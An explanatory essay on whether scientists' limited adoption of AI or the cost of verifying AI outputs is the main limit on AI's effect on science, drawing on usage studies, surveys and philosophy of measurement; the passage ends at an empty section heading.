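# Will AI transform scientific practice? Scientists' adoption of AI and the cost of checking its outputs

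## What is the disagreement about?

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write analysis code, predict how proteins fold, propose hypotheses and prove theorems. Some of these tasks used to take a research group months or years, and AI can now return an answer in minutes or days. Science as a whole may not speed up as much, and people disagree about what would hold it back. Some think too few scientists use AI, or that they use it for too little of their work. Others think the main obstacle is checking whether AI's answers are right, since nobody can safely build on them until someone has done so.

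*Adoption* is the use of AI in research. It ranges from having access to AI, through occasional trial and habitual use, to handing over whole tasks. *Verification* is any work done to find out whether an AI output is correct, from reading a few lines of code to running an experiment for a year. *Experimental validation* is verification that tests a prediction against the physical world.

### The tools and the stages of a project

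Developers train a *specialised model* on scientific data to predict one kind of thing, such as the weather or the shape of a protein. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Kohli (2026), a Google DeepMind vice president, writes in the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that finding one structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The AlphaFold database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

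A *language model* is a general AI system, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, that has learned from text and can write, code and reason. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of a biologist with three untidy datasets, who can ask for a script that cleans and merges them and have it within minutes. Most use is more routine. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

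An *agent* is a language model with a goal and tools, which plans and carries out many steps by itself. In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked an agent called Co-Scientist how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance, a problem his team had spent most of a decade on. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a coalition of specialised agents that generate, evaluate and refine hypotheses. Within two days Penadés had five ranked explanations. According to Google DeepMind, the first was his team's own unpublished answer, that some of these bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

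The categories overlap, because an agent can call a specialised model as one of its tools. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, expect the next era of discovery to come from general agents rather than narrow models. For now, scientists seem to want both. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of Gemini use with a survey of more than 600 scientists. It found that they use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscript work, and specialised models for predictions and data within a field. The difference matters for checking because a protein model answers one question in one format, so its developers can score it against thousands of measured structures. There is no comparable set of measurements for scoring open-ended hypotheses about bacteria.

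Sources divide research projects into different stages. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) lists ideation, data and coding, execution, and writing, in chronological order. Google DeepMind identifies ideation, the search for the best candidate solution, and validation. In the combined sequence, scientists have an idea, gather data and write code, run the analysis or experiment, and write up the result, and then reviewers and other scientists decide whether to rely on it. Verification can happen at every stage. A *bottleneck* is the stage that limits total output, so speeding up the others helps little. The disagreement is about which stage is now the bottleneck.

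### The two views

The *adoption view* is the claim that scientists' limited use of AI is the main thing holding back its effect on science. Manyika and Hassabis, two Google executives, argue for part of this view in *AI is transforming science* (2026). They call AI's benefits "largely untapped" and argue that more scientists need access to the right tools, technology and partnerships. Their best evidence is AlphaFold's database, which more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used, more than a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. The full view also holds that scientists who already have the tools would achieve more by using them habitually and delegating larger tasks. If it is right, reliable output will rise as use spreads, and training and subscriptions will be worth their cost even where nobody builds a new laboratory.

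The *verification view* holds that the cost of checking AI outputs is the main limit on AI's effect on science. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, argues that machines can now propose explanations faster than researchers can test them, and that experiments, clinical trials and peer review do not scale at the same rate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the cost of one more hypothesis approaches zero while the cost of a physical test stays roughly the same, so automating hypothesis generation moves the backlog to the laboratory. On this view, AI use keeps rising and untested and unchecked results pile up, while the stock of findings that others can rely on grows much more slowly.

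Some unchecked AI output is easy to see. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues, for example, report a queue of hypotheses waiting for bench time. Other unchecked output is hidden in the work that builds on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, use the term "verification debt" for checking that is still outstanding when an AI contribution passes into a later claim or decision. For example, a suggested mechanism becomes the reason for choosing a measurement, or a draft method becomes the analysis code, before anyone has examined it.

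Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the problem is new because AI has made plausible papers easy to produce without making them comparably easier to check. Unreliable papers have always existed, but making one plausible used to take expertise, labour and time, and that effort kept many out of the literature. Ma doubts that better models alone will help, since paper mills and careless authors can go on using worse ones. There is also some evidence that AI-generated ideas look better than they are. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 survey of AI across the research lifecycle, cites work by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent merit than human ideas did once people carried them out.

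The Penadés case can be used to support both views. Google DeepMind says that getting the answer in two days at the start would have saved his team years. That is true if they spent most of the decade looking for the right idea, but it would have saved less time if they spent most of it proving the idea. Penadés could recognise the top-ranked explanation as correct only because his laboratory had already done the work.

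Suppose a laboratory can test 50 compounds a year, and 2 in every 100 candidates work. (That share, before any screening, is the *base rate*.) It would find one useful compound a year. If a tool gave it a hundred times as many candidates but could not rank them, it would still find one a year. If a tool instead picked better candidates, so that 10 in every 100 compounds tested worked, the laboratory would find five a year with the same equipment and staff. So a fixed capacity for testing is not enough to prove the verification view, which also depends on AI being better at producing candidates than at sorting them.

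Some who call for wider access to AI also report problems with checking its outputs. Google DeepMind urges governments to give all scientists access to agents and, in the same article, warns that validation is the new bottleneck. Manyika, who co-wrote the appeal for access, also co-wrote the Google study that reports the backlog of untested hypotheses. Google sells AI tools and gains from wider use, so its warnings about checking are more persuasive than its claims about untapped benefits.

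### Measurement and machine output

Scientists rely on thermometers and balances every day without redoing the measurements, so one can reasonably ask why an AI output should need more checking than an instrument reading. Kohli places AI in the same line of instruments as the telescope and the microscope, a comparison that is partly right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes measurement as an interaction between an object, an instrument and an environment. The instrument's final state, such as the digits on its display, is called an *indication*. A measurement *outcome* is a claim about the object and includes an uncertainty, such as a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. To infer the outcome from the indication, scientists calibrate the instrument against reference standards and correct for known disturbances. They therefore have a causal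 link to the object and an error model, which is an account of how far off the result is likely to be and why.

AlphaFold infers a protein's structure from its sequence, using patterns in structures that people measured earlier, and has no contact with the protein itself. Training this kind of network means searching for a function that approximates the one behind the observed data. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that nobody can know in advance whether a given network can represent that function. People judge whether an output is correct by comparing it with the *ground truth*, a trusted measurement or proof that has to come from outside the model.

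In a small experiment reported in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They measured the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous patch of tissue above a random clear one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. Pizzochero and Ratti reasonably call this good generalisation, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 2 in 100 to about 6 in 100 (a rough figure, since results varied between training runs). The network's labels look the same in both hospitals. Pizzochero and Ratti could detect the drop because pathologists had already marked the second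 hospital's slides by hand.

The paper draws a wider conclusion from philosophers' distinction between *predicting* evidence and *accommodating* it, which means succeeding on evidence that a theory was built to fit. It argues that most successful outputs of machine-learning models lean towards accommodation, because the new input shares its patterns with the training data. If this is right, many correct answers on familiar cases give only weak support for an answer about an unfamiliar case, which is often the kind scientists want to know about.

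Language models' errors are hard to spot because they read as well as correct answers. An invented reference looks like a real one, and Celik and Al-Hashimi note a subtler error, a real reference that does not support the claim it is cited for. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) says that researchers can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work. That is too strong, since anyone can look up a cited passage in a few minutes, but it is close to true of a long chain of reasoning in which one false step invalidates the conclusion.

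Instruments rely on models too, so the contrast is one of degree. A measuring rod changes length with temperature, and scientists correct for this with a theoretical equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the apparent circularity of using a mercury thermometer, which works by expansion, to test whether things expand when they warm up. Calibrating the mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer avoids the circularity, because using the gas thermometer does not presuppose the same law.

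The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, is further along the scale. Its data are so sparse that many very different images would fit them, so astronomers use algorithms with built-in assumptions to choose among them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reports that some astronomers regard those algorithms as part of the telescope. Doboszewski and Elder, who are philosophers, would accept machine learning there too, even if nobody can follow its inner workings, but only where other methods can independently check the result.

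By that standard, some AI outputs come fairly close to measurements. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure it predicts, and statisticians can correct a batch of predictions using a smaller set of real measurements. Open-ended scientific reasoning by AI has nothing comparable yet, and Google DeepMind calls calibrating confidence in that setting an unsolved problem.

### Ways of checking and what they cost

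The table runs from the cheapest kind of verification to the most expensive. The order is approximate and changes from field to field.

| Kind of verification | What it can establish | Usual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with held-out data (measured cases that the model did not see in training) | Average accuracy on similar cases | Minutes of computing, once the measurements exist |
| Checking sources and code | Whether a source supports the claim; whether the code does what the study needs | Minutes to days of a researcher's time |
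| Computer-checked proof | Whether a conclusion follows from a formal statement | Computing time, plus the labour of putting the problem and proof into formal language |
| Expert review | Whether the evidence, methods and assumptions support the claim | Hours to weeks of a specialist's time, for every reviewer |
| Experiment | Whether a prediction holds in the physical world | Days to years, plus materials and equipment |

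The check in the first row takes little work only because someone has already done the work in the last row. AlphaFold's developers could train and score it on protein structures that laboratories had gathered over decades. Where such data don't exist, the experiments still have to be done. In materials science, GNoME, another specialised model from Google DeepMind, produced 2.2 million candidate materials and marked 380,000 of them as stable, but Kohli says that chemists still have to make and test the most promising ones. In medicine, the last row can mean a clinical trial. *AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is about the hardest cases, in which the ground truth is expensive, delayed, incomplete or unavailable.

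Mathematics is the main exception, thanks to *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Even there, the effort of checking depends on what people want to know. AI generated some 17 million lines of Lean to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, independent researchers reported that the code compiles within hours but expect that understanding it may take years. Mathematicians also have to judge for themselves whether a formal statement captures the problem they meant.

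Ma explains in detail why expert review takes so much work. A reviewer has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author left unstated, and check that the evidence supports the claims. The author either worked through that structure once or left it to an AI system, but every later reader who wants to be sure of the claims has to reconstruct it.

*Verification overhead* is the time or money spent checking AI outputs, as a share of what the AI saves or of the whole project. If a script saves a biologist five hours and testing it takes two, the overhead is 40% of the saving, and the tool is worth using. Let *s* be the time a tool saves, *v* the time spent checking, and *e* the expected time lost to errors that the check misses. The tool saves time overall only when *s* > *v* + *e*. If the same biologist asks for an unfamiliar statistical method that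 also saves five hours, but she needs six to satisfy herself that it is sound, she is better off not using it.

A survey would count her as a scientist who does not use AI for statistics, and an advocate of the adoption view might want to send her on a course. The course could work if it taught her to check the method in an hour. But she was put off by the effort of checking, so both views would then be partly true of her. Google DeepMind makes the same connection, saying that catching a model's mistakes can require a scientist with deep expertise, and that this makes scientists understandably cautious about agents. Heavy use is no easier to interpret, because a scientist can also keep *v* low by not checking, leaving errors to turn up later in somebody else's work. A fairer test would give scientists better access without changing the effort of checking. The adoption view predicts more reliable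 findings, while the verification view predicts that many scientists would still decline to use AI and the rest would produce more unchecked results.

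## How widely do scientists already use AI, and for what?

The adoption view can only be right if scientists are leaving a lot of useful AI unused. Many might not use AI at all (a gap in *breadth*), or those who do might use it for only a small part of their work (a gap in *depth*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study of scientists' use of AI in autumn 2026. Together with a few surveys by others, these studies suggest that the breadth gap is now fairly small and the depth gap is large.

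### How many scientists use AI

The highest figure for AI use comes from the Google study by Codreanu and colleagues, who surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of them, 46.6% said they use AI intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that the scientists came from online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent AI users.

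Elsevier, an academic publisher, found lower use in its earlier worldwide surveys, with 37% of researchers using AI tools in their work in 2024 and 58% in 2025 (Aiken et al., 2026). Another rise of 21 percentage points would bring the figure to 79% in 2026, so the passing of a year may explain more than half of the difference between 58% and Google's 93%. The online panel and the choice of two rich countries could explain much of the rest.

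Use has grown faster than training or enthusiasm. Only 27% of the researchers in the 2025 survey thought they had adequate training in AI tools, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals* (2026) reports that almost half of the scientists who responded felt broadly negative about AI tools, and that many felt pressure to use them anyway for fear of being left behind. Most of the scepticism was about generative tools such as ChatGPT rather than specialised models. Scientists chose whether to answer, and people with strong feelings are more likely to, so the poll is a poor guide to how many scientists dislike AI. It does show that scientists can use AI regularly without thinking well of it.

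AI companies also have usage records, which don't depend on people's memories. Codreanu and colleagues started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini. Most were unrelated to science, so the team used software to remove private and educational use, kept the occupations in which research is common, and then selected the scientific work. Scientific occupations made up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. This supports the claim that scientists use AI more than most workers do, but it doesn't show what share of scientists use it.

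OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, reported in January that roughly 1.3 million people a week used it for advanced science and mathematics. It also cited a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the world's population, or some 8 million people, are scientists. These figures don't show that one scientist in six uses ChatGPT, because the 1.3 million include students and engineers. The report is more informative about how heavily people use it, since these users sent about 8.4 million messages a week, or roughly one each per day. OpenAI gave the same user and message counts in July, so they can't be used to judge growth during 2026.

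Counts of chatbot users also leave out specialised models, which the scientists in Google's survey use about as much as they use coding assistants. A structural biologist who relies on AlphaFold every week and never opens a chatbot would not appear in any of the companies' message records.

### What they use it for

The OpenAI study is the most detailed on academics. Liao and colleagues analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists in a programme that gives academics free access to OpenAI's best models, and surveyed 251 members. The programme is open to researchers at universities with a high level of research activity. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), more than 13,000 people applied in the first wave, and the company decided to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery. Because every member chose to apply, the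 study is good evidence of how willing users use ChatGPT, but it can't be used to estimate how many scientists are willing to use it.

Reading and learning took up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication took up 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. The report says 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. This is weak evidence of a large change in how scientists get their ideas, because a scientist needed to send only three such messages to count, and the average scientist in the study sent about 320 messages in all. Scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had in 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific problem to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose research questions in 23%.

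*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports, citing Nature's coverage, that more than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid. It also cites Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, who says that most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few authors do. Counting declarations in published papers would therefore greatly underestimate adoption.

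*How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looks at a wider group of researchers. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general-purpose apps and 78,135 in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The study compares each kind of task's share of sessions with its share of scientists' research time.

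| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data analysis ranks first in both products, while writing's share of Claude sessions is twice its share of research time. Data gathering takes more research time than any other activity in the table, but its share of sessions is less than half its share of research time. Much of it is physical work, such as collecting clinical samples, which a chatbot can do little to help with. Purely digital gathering, such as collecting data online, may even have a larger share of sessions than of research time. These findings are from 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a detailed Korean summary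 of the report.

The low figure for ideas is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists the explanations Anthropic considered. Scientists may prefer to think of ideas themselves, may find AI weak at it, or may develop ideas during sessions that Anthropic counted as something else, such as data analysis. The figure was 8% in a separate sample from Claude Science, a product made for researchers. The OpenAI and Anthropic results are compatible, since most scientists can occasionally try AI for ideas while ideas remain a small part of their use.

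Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas first and data gathering second in importance to their results. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that scientists use AI where it already performs well and not on the problems they find hardest. This is probably partly true, but the comparison is between two different groups. The survey respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, whereas computer science was the largest field in the sessions. Computer scientists might have ranked data gathering much lower.

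### Differences between fields

Fields with more researchers generally have more Claude sessions. Computer science has 11.9% of sessions, engineering 8.4% and medicine 7.7%. Medicine has fewer sessions than its very large number of researchers would suggest, and so does chemistry. Computer science, mathematics, statistics and the social sciences have more sessions than their numbers of researchers would suggest.

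The differences are much larger on Claude Code. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of its sessions, nearly eight times their share of researchers. Researchers in AI and machine learning are 1.2% of the total and account for 15.2% of sessions. Anthropic assigned each session to a field by its research topic, so a chemist's code should count as chemistry rather than computer science.

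AI use also differs within fields, between computer work and laboratory work. Computational biologists and computational neuroscientists use Claude heavily, although the figures for laboratory science as a whole are low. Roboticists also use it heavily, even though they work with physical machines. Chemists and biologists may use more AI than these figures suggest, because Claude's records don't include their use of specialised models.

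Another count suggests that fields differ less in the share of scientists who use Claude Code than in how much those scientists use it. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* looked at scientists who had linked their profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to their ORCID, an identifier for researchers. About 2.1% of them were using Claude Code in February 2026. The share ranged from about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science to 3.4% among economists and other social scientists, a much smaller spread than in Anthropic's session figures. The two counts differ in date and method, so the comparison is loose. Both could be right if every field had a few users and computing had many who kept the agent running all day.

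Mathematics is near the bottom of that count but above average in Claude's general apps, because most mathematicians need proofs more often than programs. Timing also matters. In July OpenAI wrote that, within six months, AI had gone from occasional use on isolated problems to a more regular part of mathematical research.

### How reliable are the classifications?

To protect users' privacy, the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did not read the conversations they studied. Software sorted the conversations by field and task, and the researchers saw only the labels. Anthropic used a language model for this and tested it on 5,000 artificial transcripts whose correct labels it knew. 박 reports that the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Half of the transcripts contained the wording of the label, which made them easier to classify. On the other half,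 the model chose the right task 64% of the time.

Errors of this size matter a great deal for a claim about any one of the more than 7,000 narrow tasks in Anthropic's scheme. They matter less for the broad categories in the table, where confusing two kinds of data analysis changes nothing. Anthropic also repeated its analysis using only the 60% or so of sessions in which the model was most confident, and the main correlations moved by no more than 0.04. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently and with high confidence.

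In a separate account of sharing its usage data with outside researchers, Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. OpenAI's study has the same weakness, because no human checked its labels against the messages. The shares of research time in the table are also estimates, from a dataset built with a language model. Much of the best evidence on adoption therefore consists of AI outputs that outsiders can't verify.

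The research institute Ai2 has released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its scientific tools. As Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* points out, earlier reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave only totals, without the data behind them. Anyone can read Ai2's queries to check how they were classified, though they come only from people who use Ai2's tools.

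### Handing over larger tasks

A scientist who hands ChatGPT a two-day analysis changes more of their work with that one request than a scientist who asks it to polish 20 abstracts a week. OpenAI estimated how long each requested task would take a person unaided. Among the fifth of researchers who use AI most within their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among everyone else.

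Those percentages understate how much of the work is in long tasks. Suppose a heavy user makes 100 requests, 7 of them for four hours of work each, and assume the other 93 are for 15 minutes each. The long tasks would add up to 28 hours and the short ones to about 23. Long tasks would then make up more than half of the work that heavy users give to AI, and more than a third for other researchers.

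Anthropic's figures may also miss some of the heaviest scientific use. They cover only individual subscriptions, so they leave out accounts that a university buys for its staff. The Claude Code sample excludes programs that call the model automatically, such as one that a laboratory runs overnight on thousands of files.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of coding agents doubled among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed, from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. The March figure is about ten times the 2.1% found in GitHub profiles a month earlier. Most of that difference is probably because the survey asked quantitative researchers about any coding agent, while the GitHub study looked for a single product among scientists of all kinds.

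In a randomised trial from the same project, Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet taken up coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. In this group, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. For cleaning data, the figures were 34% and 25%, and for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions, they were 39% and 28%. Free access raised use by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task, but for each task more than half of the people who received it still did not use AI.

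### How much room is left

AI has limited room to spread to more scientists, at least in rich countries. If 80% of scientists now use AI, persuading the rest would increase the number of users by a quarter. If Google's figure of 93% is right, it would increase the number by about 8%. There may be more room in poorer countries, which the survey of American and British scientists did not cover.

Scientists could use AI much more deeply than they do. About 46% of the scientists in Google's survey use AI frequently or sometimes but not intensively, and even the heaviest ChatGPT users in OpenAI's data make more than 90% of their requests for tasks of under four hours. None of the three companies measured the most useful figure, the share of all scientific analysis, writing or coding that involves AI. For example, data analysis could make up half of Claude Code sessions even if scientists did most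 of their analyses without AI.

Scientists cannot yet expand their use of AI much in some research tasks. Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could in theory perform each task. Scientists used Claude for the top fifth of tasks about twice as much as the time spent on those tasks would predict, and Claude Code about four times as much. They hardly used either for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. So scientists already favour the tasks that AI does well, and promoting wider use would do little for the lowest-rated tasks. The best opportunity is in computer-based work that AI can already do but scientists still do themselves, especially longer analysis and coding tasks.

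## Is scientists' reluctance the main barrier?

According to the adoption view, the quality of AI's work has little to do with why scientists don't hand it more of their coding and analysis. They may be unaware of what it can do, lack the money or training to use it, or worry about what colleagues will think.

Few people defend the view in full, but several hold much of it. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang argues that getting scientists to adopt AI coding tools faster should be a "national imperative". In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, the political scientist Rainey (2026) writes that critics of agents "can no longer dispute the benefits", and worries that researchers may underuse AI as well as overuse it. Google similarly calls for wider access to AI.

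### The lesson of electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to raise productivity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity driving machinery in American factories. They took roughly another 20 years to reach half. Many early adopters put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them build cheaper single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

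A scientist who only asks ChatGPT to polish abstracts is a bit like the owner who replaced the steam engine and changed nothing else. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes how he instead stopped trying to force Claude into his existing way of working and let it look for problems that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but uninteresting at first, so Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the work towards questions their fields cared about. This is one enthusiast's account, published by the company that makes Claude, but it fits David's story.

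However, David's history supports the adoption view less than it seems to. The owners who bought motors early and gained little from them were held back by unsuitable buildings, not by reluctance. The history suggests that science will have to reorganise before it benefits fully from AI, but both views can accept that. Science might need better habits, as the adoption view holds, or more laboratories, test data and reviewers, as the verification view holds.

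### Training, money and norms

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, cite a 2023 Nature survey of more than 1,600 researchers. Among those who had tried AI, 80% said a lack of skills or skilled researchers kept them from using it more, and 70% blamed a lack of training resources. Half mentioned funding, 35% computing power and 30% data. Researchers who had never used AI mostly said it wasn't useful for their work.

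Some people who had never tried AI were surely right about whether it would be useful to them, although an advocate of the adoption view would say they couldn't know. The survey is also old. In 2023, using AI in research often meant training a model, which takes programming skills that a chatbot user doesn't need.

Training still matters, partly because using AI well includes knowing when not to use it. Ntampaka et al. (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, argue that researchers need practice to recognise when AI will speed up a task and when it will create unnecessary work. Researchers seem to want help with this. Most of the public policy researchers in one association's survey did, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

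Some gaps in use are hard to explain by differences in usefulness. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, of whom 81% had used AI in their research and about a fifth regularly used coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. Researchers with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. This gender gap remained within the same discipline and career stage, and was slightly larger among researchers who had already tried AI.

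Checking an agent's code should take a female economist about as much effort as it takes a male economist at the same stage, so that effort doesn't easily explain a twofold difference. Money, confidence, the habits of close colleagues or a greater fear of criticism might explain it. Differences in research methods within a discipline could also account for some of it. The respondents had volunteered for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

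There is less evidence on professional norms. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, a 2026 comment article in Nature, reports that the preprint servers SocArXiv and PsyArXiv responded to a flood of AI papers with temporary bans or new reviewing policies. An honest author could reasonably fear that declaring AI help would subject their paper to such rules. Few authors declare AI use even where journals allow it, which suggests that many expect disclosure to hurt them in some way. But scientists who hide their use of AI are still using it, so these norms are probably most effective at deterring uses that are hard to hide, such as giving an agent a whole analysis.

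### Which scientists take up AI?

Bianchini and colleagues compared scientists who began using AI with similar scientists who didn't. They searched OpenAlex, a database of more than 230 million papers, for 47 AI terms in titles and abstracts, and picked scientists outside computer science who had published their first AI paper between 2012 and 2020. They matched 23,918 of these adopters with non-adopters who had started publishing in the same field and year. Each non-adopter had also published a non-AI paper in the same field and year as the adopter's first AI paper. This matching removes differences between fields and generations, but not differences in personal interests.

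The adopters had previously written papers with an average of 14.6 people who had used AI, compared with 9.3 for the non-adopters. About 10% of adopters worked at institutions that specialised in AI research, compared with 5% of non-adopters. The study estimates that if two scientists differed only in whether they worked at such an institution, and just one of them adopted AI, it would be the one at the institution about 64% of the time.

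Past work with computer scientists and with newcomers to research also made adoption more likely. Scientists with many collaborators inside their own field were less likely to adopt AI, and so were highly cited ones. Access to high-performance computing made no clear difference overall, though it seemed to matter in chemistry and medicine. (To find out which institutions had such computers, Bianchini and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, and mistakes in its answers could have hidden a real effect.)

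Bianchini and colleagues think scientists learn simple facts about what AI can do from their colleagues, and that these facts are enough to get them started. This supports the adoption view, because such facts are easy to spread. But a colleague who knows AI can also say whether a model's result is believable, which makes checking easier. Co-authorship records can't show which kind of help mattered.

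Only a little over half of the adopters published a second AI paper. Some had little time to do so before the data ended in 2020. But scientists were also less likely to use AI again if their first AI paper had more computer scientists among its authors, perhaps because they lacked the skills to continue without them. A scientist with a coding agent may no longer need a computer scientist to write the program, but may still need one to judge whether it is right.

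### Do scientists who use AI achieve more?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in January 2026) covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that physicists who use AI average 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for other physicists.

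The word "boosts" in that headline overstates the evidence. Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. When tested against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means it missed no AI papers and wrongly included none. It marked 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

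This method misses scientists who use ChatGPT to write code and don't mention it in the abstract. It also counts older statistical techniques as AI, and two of these, support vector machines and principal component analysis, are among the most common methods in the AI papers. The study is mostly about scientists who analyse data with machine learning, so its figures are weak evidence of how a chatbot subscription would affect scientists.

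The study also inflates the productivity gap between AI users and other scientists by counting anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user. Suppose AI had no effect on productivity, and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of being an AI paper. A scientist with 10 papers would have about a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 100 papers about a 53% chance. The AI users would still look far more productive than the others.

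Selection also takes more ordinary forms. Large, rich laboratories have more data and programmers, and would publish more in any case. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users. This comparison addresses only part of the problem, because scientists who start out alike can end up running very different laboratories. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

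Even a real increase in papers and citations would not necessarily mean more discoveries. Researchers can divide one result among several papers, and unreliable papers can attract citations for years. The Nature comment points out that such figures can't separate scientific contribution from association with a fashionable field. The verification view would also predict a rise in papers alone.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how far batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread out 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cite the same AI paper also cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think AI draws many scientists to the same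 popular results without getting them to build on each other's work. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) uses these figures to argue that AI may be narrowing science as a whole.

Science may cover less ground because of AI, but the study doesn't show this, because it compares AI papers with other papers rather than with what science would look like without AI. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their usual work, the total range could still have grown. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, and this alone could place them closer together. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI papers were more novel on average than others, though this depended on how the researchers used AI. AI papers could be more novel individually and still cluster around fewer topics, so both results could be true.

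Hao and colleagues tried to explain why AI use is concentrated on some topics. They found that the amount of available data mattered a lot, while funding priorities and a topic's original impact had almost nothing to do with it. This is the study's most useful finding for the adoption view, because neither enthusiasm nor a training course can make up for a shortage of data on a scientist's topic.

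### Trials of access

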